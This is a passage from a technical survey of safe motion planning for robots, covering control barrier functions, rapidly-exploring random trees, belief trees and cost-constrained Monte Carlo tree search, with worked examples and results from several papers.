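where $\lambda$ sets how fast the barrier may fall, as $\alpha$ did before, and $M$ is an upper bound on the size of the barrier's second derivative during the interval. The last term allows for the most that $\dot h$ can change before the next update. With $M = 5$ m/s² and an update every 0.1 seconds, it is 0.25 m/s, so a robot approaching a wall must drive 0.25 m/s slower than it otherwise could. In simulations of a wheeled robot, the tightened condition kept the robot safe where an ordinary barrier failed.

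Tightening several constraints can leave no action that satisfies them all, so Liu, Xiao and Belta also introduce a version that relaxes each constraint without losing the safety guarantee. Updating the controller more often also reduces the problem, because halving the update interval halves the correction.

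## How do planners build search trees over continuous spaces?

Planners that sample whole action sequences simulate each one from the start. If 1,000 sequences begin with nearly the same turn, the planner simulates that turn 1,000 times. A search tree stores the turn once and branches from where it ends.

Planners commonly use two kinds of search tree. One grows through the state space until a branch reaches the goal, producing a path. The other branches over decisions and their possible outcomes, producing an estimate of how good each first action is.

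### Growing a path through the state space

The best-known tree of the first kind is the *rapidly-exploring random tree* (RRT). It starts with a single vertex, the vehicle's current state, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random state from the whole space.
2. Find the vertex of the tree nearest to that state.
3. Steer from this vertex towards the random state for a fixed distance, and check the motion for collisions.
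4. If the motion is clear, add its end point as a new vertex, and store the action on the edge that leads there.

The tree spreads quickly because a vertex bordering unexplored space is the nearest vertex to many of the random states, so the planner extends it often. The search stops when a vertex lies in the goal region, and the planner finds the path by following the edges back to the start.

Since the planner checks every edge before adding it, any path in the tree satisfies a pointwise constraint according to the planner's model. The usual check tests points along the edge, so it can miss an obstacle between two of them.

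*Sampling-based Motion Planning via Control Barrier Functions* (Yang, Vang et al., 2019) replaces the collision check with a barrier filter that produces only safe motions. Its planner, CBF-RRT, picks an existing vertex at random and gives the robot a random heading and a simple command such as "go forward". The robot follows the filtered command for a fixed time, and the resulting motion becomes a new edge. If the filter finds no safe action, the planner adds no edge. Each vertex also stores the robot's arrival time because the obstacles may move, and the planner must know their motion in advance.

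Combining the filter with a tree lets the planner continue from another vertex when the filter steers the robot into a dead end. It also removes the search for nearest neighbours, which saves time. But if the planner picks vertices uniformly, it extends crowded parts of the tree as readily as the border, and Yang and colleagues note that the choice of distribution drastically changes how the tree grows. *Adaptive Sampling-based Motion Planning with Control Barrier Functions* (Ahmad, Belta and Tron, 2022) combines barriers with RRT*, a variant of RRT that keeps rearranging the tree to shorten its paths. The paper uses the cross-entropy method to concentrate the random states in promising regions.

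### Trees of beliefs

When noise disturbs the motion, a vertex can hold a probability distribution over positions instead of a single position. Chance-constrained RRT (Luders, Kothari and How, 2010) uses these distributions to limit the probability of a collision. *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning* (Mazouz, Ho and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to robots that move continuously but receive sensor readings only at intervals.

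The planner grows its tree much like an RRT. It draws a random Gaussian belief, finds the nearest belief in the tree, applies a random action for a random time and predicts the resulting belief. It must make this prediction before any sensor readings exist, so it adds up two sources of spread. One is the error in the robot's future position estimates, which grows between readings and shrinks at each one. The other is how far those estimates will deviate from the planned path before feedback corrects them.

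The check then reduces to one number per obstacle. Draw a straight line between the obstacle and the planned position, and let $d$ be the distance from the position to the line and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the belief in that direction. The belief is acceptable if

$$h(b) = d - z_\delta\,\sigma \ge 0,$$

where $z_\delta$ is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability $\delta$. The planner splits the total permitted risk equally among all the constraints, including limits on the actions. With a total of 10% and ten constraints, each gets 1%, so $z_\delta$ is 2.33. If $\sigma$ is 0.3 units, the path must stay 0.7 units from the line.

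The 10% limit applies to each instant rather than to the whole run, but the check is stricter than the limit requires because it splits the risk and replaces obstacles with lines.

Earlier belief trees applied such a check only at discrete instants. Mazouz and colleagues also check the motion between those instants, using a barrier condition on $h$. To measure the difference, they generated 100 plans for each environment and simulated them 5,000 times with noise. The table gives the results for the RRT version in four environments, ordered from easiest to hardest.

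| Environment | Safe and reached goal: discrete check | Safe and reached goal: continuous check | Met chance constraint: discrete check | Met chance constraint: continuous check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 100% | 61% | 100% |
| 4 | 31% | 100% | 14% | 98% |
| 5 | 15% | 100% | 4% | 97% |
| 6 | 6% | 95% | 0% | 91% |

In the hardest environment, which has a narrow passage, every plan made with discrete checks passed its own planner's check, but none met the chance constraint when also tested between the checked instants. Planning with continuous checks took at most about a third longer, and in some environments it was faster.

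Even the continuous version broke the constraint in 9% of cases there, although the theorem guarantees that every plan it returns is safe. The theorem assumes that the barrier condition holds at every moment, but the program tests it on a fine time grid, so the check is only approximate between grid points. The experiment also does not show how much the barrier condition contributes, because Mazouz and colleagues did not compare it with a plain collision check on an equally fine grid.

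### What probabilistic completeness promises

RRT is *probabilistically complete*, meaning that if a path with some clearance exists, the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the number of iterations grows. Ahmad and colleagues prove that their barrier version of RRT* keeps this property.

The promise says nothing about how long the search takes. Suppose that each iteration has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through a narrow gap and completing the path. After $k$ iterations, the probability of success is

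$$1-(1-0.0001)^k,$$

which is about 10% after 1,000 iterations, 63% after 10,000 and 95% after 30,000. A planner that stops after 1,000 iterations without a path cannot tell whether no path exists or whether it needed more time. If the vehicle must move anyway, it still needs a backup plan.

Completeness also depends on the planner's safety check. The theorem for belief trees covers only paths that this check can certify. If the only route leads through a gap that is safe but too narrow for the check to certify, the planner will never find it. Completeness does not guarantee safety either, since a planner with a faulty collision check can be complete and still return a path through a wall.

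### A tree of decisions and outcomes

An RRT path is a fixed route, even if feedback keeps the vehicle close to it. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) instead approximates the conditional plan from the first section, with separate actions for different outcomes. Its tree alternates between states, where the planner picks an action, and actions, after which chance determines the next state. Each simulation has four phases:

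1. *Selection*: start at the current state and follow promising actions down to a node that can take a new child.
2. *Expansion*: add the child.
3. *Simulation*: from there, let a simple default policy, such as "steer towards the goal", act until the horizon.
4. *Backpropagation*: use the total reward to update the average of every node along the way.

When time runs out, the vehicle carries out the best first action, and the planner replans.

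The usual selection rule is an upper confidence bound. As Xiao, Darvariu and colleagues (2025) write it in *Gaussian Process Aggregation for Root-Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search with Continuous Actions*, the planner picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average reward after action $a$, $N(s)$ counts the visits to the state and $N(s,a)$ the visits to the action. The second term is large for actions that the planner has rarely tried. After 100 visits, suppose that one action averages 0.7 over 80 visits and another averages 0.6 over 20. With $C = 0.5$, the scores are 0.87 and 0.94, so the planner tries the second action again. With $C = 0.1$, they are 0.73 and 0.67, and it stays with the first.

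This rule maximises expected reward, so unsafe outcomes affect it only through penalties; the next section adds a cost budget.

### Widening the tree gradually

An action with no visits has an infinite bonus, so the planner tries every action once before it repeats any. When actions are continuous, it would try a new one in every simulation and never look more than one step ahead.

*Progressive widening* limits a node with $N$ visits to $kN^\alpha$ actions, where $k > 0$ and $0 < \alpha < 1$. With $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, 100 visits allow 20 actions and 10,000 visits allow 200. Between additions, the planner chooses among the actions it already has.

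Two hundred actions are plenty for a steering angle, but for a robot with six joints they allow only $200^{1/6}$, or about 2.4, values per joint. The number of actions also falls quickly with depth. If 10,000 simulations spread evenly over 200 actions, each action gets 50 visits. With deterministic outcomes, the next state then has room for 14 actions with three or four visits each, and the state after that for only three. The selection rule lets the search go deeper in good branches by giving them more visits, which leaves fewer for the others.

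Whether a planner finds a safe action can depend on how many actions it tries. If 5% of the possible actions are safe and the planner draws actions at random, the chance that 20 actions include no safe one is 36%. With 200 actions, it is less than 1 in 20,000. A state deep in the tree may therefore seem to have no safe action only because the planner has tried too few there.

### Choosing better actions to try

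A planner can use the results of earlier actions to choose new ones, rather than adding them at random. *Voronoi progressive widening* divides the action space into cells, each containing the points nearer to one tried action than to any other. The planner draws some new actions from the whole space, and these mostly fall into large, unexplored cells. It draws others from the cell of the best action so far. It doesn't need to compute the cells, because it can draw random actions until one is nearer to the best action than to any other tried action.

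Bayesian optimisation instead fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results. The model assumes that similar actions earn similar rewards, and predicts the value of an untried action and how uncertain that prediction is. The planner then proposes an action whose predicted value is high or still uncertain. The time to fit the model grows with the cube of the number of actions tried, so the method is mainly useful when simulations are slow.

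Xiao and colleagues also use a Gaussian process, but after the search. They run eight trees in parallel from the same state, discard the first actions that got few visits, fit the model to the rest and return the action with the highest predicted value. In six test environments, this method did better overall than earlier ways of combining trees, although its advantage shrank as the number of simulations grew. The returned action may be one that no tree has tried, so it can be unsafe in the same way as an average of safe plans. A safer variant returns the nearest action that the trees did try.

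A neural network trained on earlier searches can also propose actions. In *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions*, Saha, Hong and colleagues (2026) apply this to a robot arm that packs objects onto a shelf, where an early placement can block a later one. The network first learns from demonstrations with single objects, then proposes grasps and placements inside a tree with progressive widening. A second network estimates the probability that each leads to success. After a set number of simulations, both networks train on the resulting trees, which improves the next search.

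Saha and colleagues train the policy on every feasible action in the trees, including those that did not lead to a solution, so that it proposes infeasible actions less often without narrowing to a small set of actions. They report that the method outperformed imitation learning, reinforcement learning and other search methods in simulation and on a real robot. But when the robot acts, it uses only the networks, without search or a simulator. This saves computing time but omits the check that a planner makes before each action.

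### Moving an action that is already in the tree

A planner can also improve an action already in the tree by following the gradient of its estimated value. The outcomes below that action were simulated before the change, so keeping them unchanged biases the estimate, while discarding them wastes the simulations.

Lev-Yehudi, Novitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Gradient Monte Carlo Tree Search for Non-Parametric Continuous (PO)MDPs*, keep the outcomes but reweight them. If an action moves from $a$ to $a'$, an old outcome $s'$ gets the weight

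$$\frac{p(s' \mid s,a')}{p(s' \mid s,a)}.$$

For example, suppose that a vehicle moves the planned distance plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each outcome is weighted by its probability density under the new plan divided by its density under the old one. When the planned distance changes from 1 to 1.05, an outcome at 1.1 gets a weight of 1.45 and one at 0.9 gets 0.54. If every outcome of an action has a low weight, the planner draws a new outcome. The method therefore needs the probability density of each outcome, which many simulators do not provide directly.

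Lev-Yehudi and colleagues compared planners with and without gradient steps in 20 matched pairs, each over 1,000 runs with the same number of simulations. Gradient steps significantly improved the result in ten pairs, made it worse in three and made no significant difference in seven. The largest gains came in two tasks where a car must build up speed to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit. But the planners with gradient steps were 10 to 35 times slower when the state was known and 2 to 20 times slower when it was not. On one of the hill tasks, planning took 0.74 seconds with gradient steps and 0.03 seconds without them. A planner without gradient steps could run many more simulations in the extra time, so the comparison does not show which method is better for a vehicle that must plan within a fixed time.

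### When the outcomes are continuous too

Noisy outcomes cause the same problem as continuous actions. If an action leads to a slightly different state every time, each simulation creates a new child with a single visit, and the tree again stays shallow. *Double progressive widening* uses a second rule of the same form to limit the number of outcomes per action. Once an action reaches its limit, the simulation continues from one of the existing outcomes. With $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, an action with 50 visits keeps 14 outcomes.

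This can go badly wrong when the agent cannot observe its state. In a simple version of the search, each simulation carries one possible position through the tree, and the planner creates a child for each sensor reading. A continuous sensor almost never gives the same reading twice, so each child comes from a single simulation and stores only that simulation's position. Later simulations that pass through the child continue from that position, so the belief there collapses to a single state.

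In the earlier example, an agent in the dark can find its position by moving towards a light. With collapsed beliefs, the planner predicts that a single reading in the dark will reveal the position exactly, so it assigns no value to visiting the light. It also misjudges danger. If a child node stores the position 11.9, the planner calculates that an agent standing still is at no risk from the cliff that begins at 12, even though the correct belief may put nearly half of its probability beyond the edge.

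Storing a proper belief in every child fixes this. The particle-filter tree that Lev-Yehudi and colleagues build on represents the belief by a set of sampled states, called particles, and updates the whole set after each action and sensor reading. The tree then branches over these beliefs, which requires simulating every particle. The particles can still miss rare dangers. If 1% of the belief lies beyond the cliff, a set of 50 independent particles misses those states entirely about 60% of the time. Another method, POMCPOW, starts each child with one particle and adds weighted ones as more simulations pass through it.

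### What recent work proves about continuous search

Progressive widening limits how many actions the planner tries, but it doesn't ensure that they cover the space well. In *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, 2025), the planner instead halves the action space, then repeatedly halves the more promising region. A region's score includes its average reward, a bonus for few visits and an allowance for its size, since a large region may contain actions much better than those tried.

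Dam also changes the usual exploration bonus. The standard formula assumes that an action's average reward stays the same, but in a tree that average shifts as the search below the action improves. Dam therefore uses a bonus that grows faster with the number of simulations, so the planner keeps returning to actions that looked poor early on.

The paper proves that the error in the estimated value shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-\zeta}$, up to a constant, where $n$ is the number of simulations and $\zeta$ is below 0.5. At $\zeta = 0.25$, halving this bound takes 16 times as many simulations. An earlier method, POLY-HOOT, had the same kind of guarantee only for deterministic problems. The new proof allows random outcomes but assumes finitely many states, a fixed search depth and a reward that varies smoothly near the best action.

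Dam tested the method on simulated robots with noise in their actions, motion and observations. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Humanoid (17 action dimensions) | Hopper (3 action dimensions) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid of actions | −137 ± 45 | 5,217 ± 180 |
| Progressive widening | −90 ± 24 | 5,219 ± 1,385 |
| Voronoi partition | −49 ± 10 | 412 ± 29 |
| POLY-HOOT | −44.4 ± 3.3 | 13,231 ± 2,844 |
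| Dam's method, best setting | −44.1 ± 6.2 | 13,348 ± 6,110 |

Dividing the space clearly did better than progressive widening on Hopper, but its gain over POLY-HOOT is well within the margins of error. Dam attributes the Voronoi method's collapse on Hopper to its assumption that outcomes are deterministic. In 17 dimensions, halving each dimension once produces 131,072 regions, so the planner can refine only a tiny part of the space.

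Depth is the other obstacle. A tree that tries ten actions per state and ten outcomes per action has 10 billion branches after five steps. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman (2026), in *Graph Sparse Sampling*, avoid this growth by drawing one shared set of states for each future step. Every action at one step uses the whole set for the next step, weighting each state by how likely the action is to lead there:

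$$\hat Q(s,a) = \frac{\sum_j \rho_j\,\big(r(s,a,s_j) + \gamma \hat V(s_j)\big)}{\sum_j \rho_j}, \qquad \rho_j = \frac{p(s_j \mid s,a)}{q(s_j)}.$$

Here $q$ is the distribution from which the planner drew the shared states. With finitely many actions, the number of states needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with the fifth power of the horizon $T$. Doubling the horizon multiplies this bound by about 32 but squares the number of branches in the tree.

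The bound also grows with the square of the largest possible $\rho_j$, so the shared states must overlap well with the outcomes of every action. If $q$ is uniform and each action leads to a region one-hundredth as wide as the space in every dimension, the largest ratio is at least 100 in a one-dimensional space and a trillion in a six-dimensional one. Concentrating $q$ on likely outcomes can reduce this ratio, but Lev-Yehudi and Indelman acknowledge that a poor choice of $q$ makes the planner use most of its computation in the wrong places. Their theorem, like Dam's, concerns expected reward and does not separately bound the probability of an unsafe run.

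In a test with eight state variables and four action dimensions, the method matched or beat both double progressive widening and Voronoi widening. It needed at most 0.7 seconds per decision, while the tree planners had up to 1 second. Some of this advantage may come from the implementation, because the shared sets allow large parallel computations that suit a graphics processor, and the tree planners used different software. In a simulated moon landing, the tree planners had better average results with short time budgets than with longer ones.

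## How does tree search keep to a cost budget?

A search tree can average the costs of its simulations as well as their rewards, which gives every action an estimated reward $Q_R$ and an estimated cost $Q_C$. The simplest way to keep to a budget is to forbid any action whose $Q_C$ exceeds it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018) tested this rule as a baseline in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*. It failed badly because early simulations act almost at random, so nearly every action's estimated cost exceeded the budget and the planner had to pick at random among forbidden actions. On a simulated rover with a cost budget of 1, its average costs ranged from 12.7 to 16.3.

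Their own planner, CC-POMCP, leaves every action available and charges for its cost. It adjusts the charge while it searches.

### Adjusting the multiplier between simulations

CC-POMCP grows an ordinary search tree. At a node with history $h$, meaning the actions and observations so far, it picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q_R(h,a) - \lambda\,Q_C(h,a) + \kappa\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{N(h,a)}}.$$

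The last term is the usual bonus for rarely tried actions, and $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, the price of one unit of cost. After each simulation, the planner finds the action $a$ that now scores best at the root without the bonus, and updates the multiplier by dual ascent:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(Q_C(h_0,a) - \hat c)\big),$$

where $h_0$ is the root, $\hat c$ the budget and $\alpha$ the step size. With a multiplier of 1, a step size of 2, an estimated cost of 0.3 and a budget of 0.1, the new multiplier is $1 + 2 \times 0.2 = 1.4$.

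Such a step can change the planner's choice. Suppose a bold action has an estimated reward of 5 and a cost of 0.3, while a cautious one has a reward of 4.65 and no cost. At a multiplier of 1, the bold action scores 4.70, so the planner chooses it. At 1.4, it scores only 4.58, so the planner chooses the cautious action. The estimated cost at the root is now 0, which is below the budget, so the multiplier starts to fall again. With shrinking step sizes, the multiplier settles near 1.17, where the two actions score the same.

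Lee and colleagues prove that this direction is correct if the planner solves the whole problem for each multiplier before changing it. They also cap the multiplier at

$$\frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{\tau(1-\gamma)},$$

where $\tau$ is the margin by which some policy stays below the budget. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the margin is 0.05 and the discount factor is 0.95, the cap is 400. In practice, CC-POMCP changes the multiplier after a single simulation, long before the tree has solved anything. The convergence theorem covers a version that resets the tree after each update, and it assumes that the errors in the cost estimates shrink as the simulations accumulate.

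### From a multiplier to an action

As in the earlier choice between stopping and going fast, the right multiplier only gives the two actions equal scores. CC-POMCP chooses randomly among actions with nearly equal scores, using probabilities that make the expected cost equal the budget. Here it takes the bold action one time in three, for an expected cost of 0.1 and a reward of 4.77. With several budgets, it finds the probabilities by solving a small linear program. In a test where every deterministic policy either exceeded the cost budget or was suboptimal, CC-POMCP converged to the optimal probabilities.

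Once the agent has acted, the planner needs a new budget for the rest of the run. If it chose action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ and expects an immediate cost of $\bar c(a)$, the new budget is

$$\hat c' = \frac{\hat c - \pi(a)\,\bar c(a) - \sum_{a'\neq a}\pi(a')\,Q_C(a')}{\gamma\,\pi(a)}.$$

The sum sets aside the cost the agent would have incurred if the draw had gone the other way. In the example, the agent has no budget left after the cautious action. After the bold action, it has 0.3 minus the cost of the action itself. If that cost was 0.05 and $\gamma$ is 0.95, the new budget is (0.3 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 0.26.

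Lee and colleagues tested CC-POMCP on Rocksample, a problem in which a rover must find and collect good rocks on a grid. Each check of a rock and each action with a negative reward adds a cost of 1. In four versions with up to 7.4 million states, CC-POMCP's average cost was between 0.09 and 0.79, within the budget of 1. An offline solver earned slightly more reward in the smallest version, exceeded the budget in the next smallest and produced no policy for the two largest.

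The experiments also included the video game Pong, with three actions and a cost for moving the paddle away from the centre. The scores are averages over games to 21 points.

| Budget | Average cost | Points: planner | Points: opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (no effect) | 133.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 99.9 | 20.7 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 20.7 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 30.4 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 2.2 | 20.1 |

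The planner used almost exactly what the budget allowed until the budget became very tight. With a budget of 20, it lost nearly all its points and still exceeded the budget by about a quarter.

### Continuous actions and sensor readings

CC-POMCP works only with a finite list of actions. Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer added double progressive widening to remove this limit. Their three planners use the same dual ascent but store beliefs differently. CPOMCP-DPW lets each node's belief collapse to a single state, as in the simple search described earlier. CPOMCPOW collects weighted particles in each node, and CPFT-DPW updates a full set of particles after every action and reading.

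The first of the three test problems is LightDark, the earlier example of an agent that starts in the dark on a line with a light and a cliff. Positions and readings are continuous, but the agent has only seven moves: 0, ±1, ±5 and ±10. Stopping within 1 unit of the origin earns 100, and stopping elsewhere loses 100. The initial belief has a standard deviation of 2, so a first move of 5 has a 0.6% chance of ending beyond the cliff's edge.

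The other two problems have continuous actions. In Van der Pol Tag, an agent chooses a direction of travel to catch a moving target, and the budget limits its use of a more accurate sensor. In Spillpoint, an operator injects carbon dioxide into an underground reservoir of uncertain shape, and leakage counts as cost.

Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues later reran two of these planners in *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* (2023), with 100 runs on LightDark and 10 on Spillpoint. The margins are standard errors.

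| Planner | LightDark reward | LightDark cost (budget 0.1) | Spillpoint reward | Spillpoint cost (budget 0.000001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPFT-DPW | 5.9 ± 7.7 | 0.000 | 1.50 ± 0.39 | 0.000000 |
| CPOMCPOW | −9.2 ± 8.0 | 0.032 ± 0.015 | 1.51 ± 0.40 | 0.000010 ± 0.000009 |

Both planners met the LightDark budget, but their average rewards were near zero, so they can't have stopped in the right place very reliably. In Spillpoint, CPOMCPOW's average leakage was ten times the budget, although ten runs are too few to measure such a small quantity.

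The scores also depend heavily on how the planner is set up. In *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, 2024), CPOMCPOW averaged 30.3 on LightDark over 100 runs, with a standard error of 7.6. The difference between −9.2 and 30.3 is too large to be due to chance.

### How exploration makes safe actions look costly

A tree planner deliberately tries bad actions, and ordinary backpropagation includes their costs in the average costs of the moves that led to them. Suppose a first move is harmless, and the agent can then choose between a safe move with cost 0 and a reckless one with cost 1. If 30 of 100 simulations tried the reckless move, the first move has an estimated cost of 0.3. The agent would never actually choose the reckless move, yet its cost counts against the harmless first move.

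The error shrinks as the search tries reckless moves less often, but a planner with little time must act before that happens. Until then, the inflated estimate raises the multiplier and steers the search away from safe moves. The problem is worse with continuous actions, because widening keeps adding new moves to try.

Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer tried passing the minimum cost up the tree instead of the average. Each node is assigned the cost of its lowest-cost action, on the assumption that the agent will act safely from there on. In their comparison, this cut the estimated costs of three actions from 0.18, 0.32 and 1.15 to 0.00, 0.00 and 0.29. With a budget of 0.1, all three actions are over budget under the original estimates, but only the third is under the corrected ones.

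### When the minimum is too optimistic

The lowest-cost continuation may not be the one that earns the reward. Suppose that after a first move the agent can wait, with reward 0 and cost 0, or rush, with reward 10 and cost 0.5. If the search mostly rushes, the first move gets a reward estimate near 10 from rushing and a cost estimate of 0 from waiting. No policy achieves both. The cost estimate of 0 lowers the multiplier, and the planner makes the first move because of its high reward estimate. At the next step, it must either wait and get no reward or rush and exceed the budget.

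Taking a minimum also favours actions that have been lucky so far. Suppose that ten actions each have a 10% chance of an accident with cost 1, and that the planner has tried each one three times. Each action has a 73% chance of having had no accident, so the chance that at least one of the ten has had none is above 99.99%. The minimum estimated cost is therefore almost certainly 0, even though the expected cost of every action is 0.1. An average over all 30 simulations would not have this bias.

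The minimum also doesn't help with accidents that the tree does not contain. If 5% of an action's possible outcomes are accidents and the tree keeps 14 outcomes, there is a 49% chance that none of the 14 is an accident. The correction therefore makes most sense when a low-cost continuation really exists, the planner has simulated it often, and taking it doesn't give up the reward.

Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer acknowledge that their planners meet the budget only in the limit of many simulations, that widening can miss high-cost branches, and that using a single multiplier for the whole tree is a weakness. Later work has addressed these problems, mostly with discrete actions.

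### A separate multiplier for each node

A good plan may include a risky action early and safer ones later. In LightDark, for example, a first move of 5 brings the agent much closer to the light, but the next move must be small. A single multiplier makes this combination hard to find. If it is low, the search chooses risky moves at both steps and exceeds the budget, while a high multiplier restricts it to safer moves at both, so it never explores the promising first move.

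Stocco and colleagues use a method they call recursive dual ascent, which gives every node its own multiplier. The search sets a new node's multiplier to its parent's value, then adjusts it by comparing the estimated cost below the node with the budget that remains there. If the budget is 0.1, the first action has an expected cost of 0.06 and the discount factor is 0.95, the next node's budget is (0.1 − 0.06)/0.95, or about 0.042.

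In LightDark, it directed 63% of the initial simulations to the move of 5, up from 49%, and the agent chose that move in 82% of runs, up from 65%. The other two tests were Spillpoint and a problem in which the agent can listen for a tiger before opening one of two doors. All three tests had discrete actions, with 3 in the tiger problem, 7 in LightDark and 20 in Spillpoint. Each entry gives the result with one multiplier first, then with local multipliers.

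| Problem | Budget | Reward | Average cost | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.9 | −4.83; −16.17 | 0.66; 0.30 | 59%; 27% |
| LightDark | 0.1 | 30.31; 28.00 | 0.092; 0.017 | 10%; 2% |
| Spillpoint | 0 | 3.90; 3.93 | 0.001; 0.001 | 80%; 90% |

The constraint that Stocco and colleagues set limits the average cost, and the planner with one multiplier already met it in the first two problems. By that standard, local multipliers made the tiger agent too cautious and reduced its reward by more than 11 points with no benefit. They did lower the share of runs over budget, which Stocco and colleagues count as an improvement and which would be one for most operators. An operator who cares about that share should constrain it directly, as the next section discusses.

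Spillpoint's budget of 0 is a pointwise constraint, and both versions violated it in at least eight of ten runs. When no cost is acceptable, one high multiplier is right at every node, so local multipliers add little. They also need more simulations, because each must converge separately and many nodes get only a few visits.

### Keeping the whole trade-off

*Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) stores a *Pareto curve* at each node instead of using a multiplier. The curve is the set of achievable cost and reward pairs that cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in the other. For the choice between waiting and rushing, it runs from cost 0 and reward 0 to cost 0.5 and reward 10, and the points in between are mixtures of the two. The curve excludes the impossible pair of cost 0 and reward 10, which minimum-cost propagation produces.

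The planner passes whole curves up the tree. For each action, it adds the curves of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and then keeps the best points across all the actions. To choose an action, it finds the corners of the curve just below and just above the budget, with costs $c_l$ and $c_h$, and picks the costlier option with probability

$$\frac{\hat c - c_l}{c_h - c_l}.$$

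For the earlier choice between a bold action with cost 0.3 and a cautious one with cost 0, this gives the bold action a probability of 0.1/0.3, or one in three. CC-POMCP reaches the same probability once its multiplier settles.

The curves also let the planner divide the budget correctly between outcomes. Kurečka and colleagues give a small example in which CC-POMCP divides it incorrectly. The budget is 0.5, and the only action leads to one of two states with equal probability. In the bad state, the agent incurs a cost of 1 whatever it does. In the good state, it can earn reward by accepting cost. The bad state contributes 0.5 to the expected cost, which uses up the budget, so the agent must accept no cost in the good state. CC-POMCP's budget update does not depend on which state the agent has reached, so the budget stays at 0.5 in both. The agent therefore incurs an expected cost of 0.5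 in the good state, which raises the overall expected cost to 0.75. Threshold UCT sets the budget to 0 in the good state and 1 in the bad one.

Kurečka and colleagues consider problems with finitely many states and actions in which some policy meets the budget. They prove that, for any tolerance, there is a number of simulations per decision that keeps the expected cost within the budget plus that tolerance, but the theorem does not specify how many simulations are needed.

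The experiments tested the planner on grid worlds and on a model of Manhattan traffic. In the grid worlds, a robot with four moves collects gold among traps. A trap can end the run in the "fatal" versions but only adds a fixed cost in the "mild" ones. In the traffic model, a driver decides which maintenance jobs to accept and incurs a cost of 0.1 for each late arrival. The table gives the share of configurations in which the average cost over 300 runs was within the budget, at the longest time limit.

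| Problem | Threshold UCT | CC-POMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal traps, small maps | 78% | 59% |
| Fatal traps, large maps | 76% | 77% |
| Mild traps, small maps | 96% | 92% |
| Mild traps, large maps | 81% | 91% |
| Manhattan | 75% | 94% |

On the larger problems, CC-POMCP met the budget at least as often as Threshold UCT, but mostly by doing very little. In Manhattan, it turned down almost every job, and Threshold UCT collected up to ten times as much reward. Kurečka and colleagues attribute this to the multiplier's slow convergence. When the multiplier stays too high, the search favors safe plans with little reward and then gathers most of its data about those plans.

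Some of Threshold UCT's failures were small. Both planners passed in every Manhattan configuration when a statistical test allowed an excess of 0.05 over the budget. But the budgets there ranged from 0 to 0.6, and an excess of 0.05 matters more when the budget is smaller.

Updating curves takes longer than updating averages. On the large maps with fatal traps, Threshold UCT completed about 1,000 simulations per decision, while CC-POMCP completed about 2,600 in the same time. None of the tests had continuous actions. With continuous actions, the curves could include only the actions that widening had already added, and many of these actions would have too few visits to give reliable points.

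### Searching over manoeuvres

Part of the difficulty comes from planning one small action at a time. COBeTS, a planner by Jamgochian and colleagues, instead searches over *options*, which are ready-made controllers that run for several steps, such as "move towards the light until the position is clear". It simulates each option to its end and treats the result as a single branch. With ten actions per step and ten outcomes per action, a complete tree over 12 steps has $10^{24}$ branches. With ten four-step options and ten outcomes per option, it has a million.

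COBeTS still uses dual ascent to choose among options, but it can guarantee staying within the budget regardless of how many simulations it runs. The planner gives each option the remaining budget, and if every option keeps its expected cost within the budget it receives, the whole run stays within the original budget. Jamgochian and colleagues tested this on LightDark with three options that met the condition from the starting belief. COBeTS stayed within the budget however few simulations it ran, whereas CPFT-DPW did so only with many.

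The guarantee leaves safety to whoever designs the options. It also requires options that can stay within any remaining budget, even zero. Under a Gaussian belief, no option near a cliff can strictly meet a budget of zero. The requirement is weaker than the one for backup plans, which must work on every run, because an option only has to meet its budget on average.

COBeTS averaged a reward of 68.6 on LightDark and 3.40 on Spillpoint, well above the rerun planners' scores, and met both budgets. Two further tests used a robot vacuum cleaner that must locate itself and reach a goal without crossing a forbidden area. It senses walls by bumping into them in one test and with a laser in the other. COBeTS averaged rewards of 5.7 and 5.2, while CPFT-DPW and CPOMCPOW scored between −4.8 and −3.8. Jamgochian and colleagues report that these two could not search deep enough to find the goal and wandered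 to avoid breaking the constraint.

COBeTS had an advantage in the comparison because its options contain expert knowledge that the other planners lacked. For example, one option in Spillpoint injects 90% of the smallest reservoir volume possible under the belief, which already solves much of the safety problem. Spillpoint was the only one of the four tests with continuous actions, and COBeTS chose from 11 options there, five of which were single actions.

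### Learning the costs before deployment

A planner can also learn in advance what actions will cost. *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) trains a *safety critic*, a group of neural networks that predict the expected future cost of an action. Training takes place offline in an accurate simulator that would be too slow for planning. The training data come from tree searches with many different multipliers, so they include cautious behaviour, reckless behaviour and cases in between, where a single action can decide whether the planner stays within budget.

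During deployment, C-MCTS has no multiplier. Whenever it expands a node $t$ steps below the root, it adds the discounted cost of the path so far to the critic's prediction $\hat Q_C$ and prunes the action $a_t$ if

$$\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i c(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^t\,\hat Q_C(s_t,a_t) > \hat c.$$

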